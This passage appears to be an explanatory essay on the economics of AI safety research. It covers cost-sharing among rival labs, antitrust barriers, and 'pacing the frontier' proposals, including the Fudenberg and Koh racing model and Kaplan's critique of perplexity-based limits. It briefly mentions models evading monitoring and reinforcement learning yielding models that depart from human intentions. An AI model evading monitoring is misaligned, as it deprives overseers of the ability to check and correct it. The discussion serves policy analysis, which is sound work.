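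Figures on safety research would be easier to manipulate. A manager could count launch testing as exploratory research, which would raise the total without any new research. The figures would be of little use unless companies used common definitions and let an outsider check a sample of projects.

### Sharing the work with rivals

If a project benefits several companies, they can share its cost. Suppose a project costs 10 and the results would be worth 8 to each of four companies. None of them would pay for it alone, because a company that did would lose 2. If they split the cost, each would pay 2.5 and gain 5.5 overall. But a company that let the other three pay would gain the full 8, so the arrangement needs a binding agreement or considerable trust.

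Felstead describes several forms of cooperation, including joint safety tests, exchanges of alignment methods, and jointly built models for safety research. Companies could also pool compute for safety work, which Felstead argues would keep safety from losing priority for lack of resources. Pooled compute would help exploratory research most directly, as long as companies didn't use all of it for tests. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent for cooperation in applied work in 2025, when they evaluated each other's models in a pilot.

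Competition law is an obstacle to cooperation between companies on safety. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even when the companies would win. Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines that recognized the benefits of collaboration between competitors. That year Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allowed.

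Individual researchers face risks too. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, whose project involved rival companies. Whoever was right about the dismissal, other researchers may now hesitate to approach a rival unless their employer has told them in writing what they may share.

### Agreeing to slow down

These measures protect research during a race, but companies could also agree to slow the race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper examines whether two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

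In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and companies can either keep pace with it or race ahead. If the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep pace. Both companies would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a disaster risk of more than 5% a year, but each might still be tempted to pull ahead. In the model, only racing is stable when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, companies could settle into either.

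Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If it raised the growth that companies could safely achieve from 5% to 7%, a disaster risk of just 3% a year would make racing the worse choice. Exploratory research could therefore be commercially valuable to companies that pace themselves. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so their model can't show whether such companies would pay for more of it.

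Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because one could build a large lead before the other responded. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information about rivals increases the danger. In their model, each team chooses its precautions once, so a leader can use the information to judge how much safety it can cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep responding to each other, which is more realistic for developers that release several models a year.

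On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a version of pacing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Pachocki had proposed the week before. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set this limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

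Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but identified three problems with perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss. The first, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

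The second problem is that a developer could cheat by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Kaplan also wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

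Pacing has a broader drawback, because an agreement to slow down could protect established companies from new competitors. Altman and Brockman themselves credit competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Such an agreement might also count as a restriction on output, one of the antitrust concerns that Felstead discusses. Legislation could deal with the antitrust problem and provide an enforcer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since set out a five-part plan for AI legislation.

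An enforced limit might protect some exploratory research better than a company's own promises. Nobody can yet reliably measure how well a model could evade monitoring, so if a limit depended on that measurement, companies would need new research before they could go beyond it. Executives would want that research to continue even in a code red, because they could not build a stronger model without it. But the research would have a deadline, and companies might staff it by taking researchers from questions that the agreement didn't mention.
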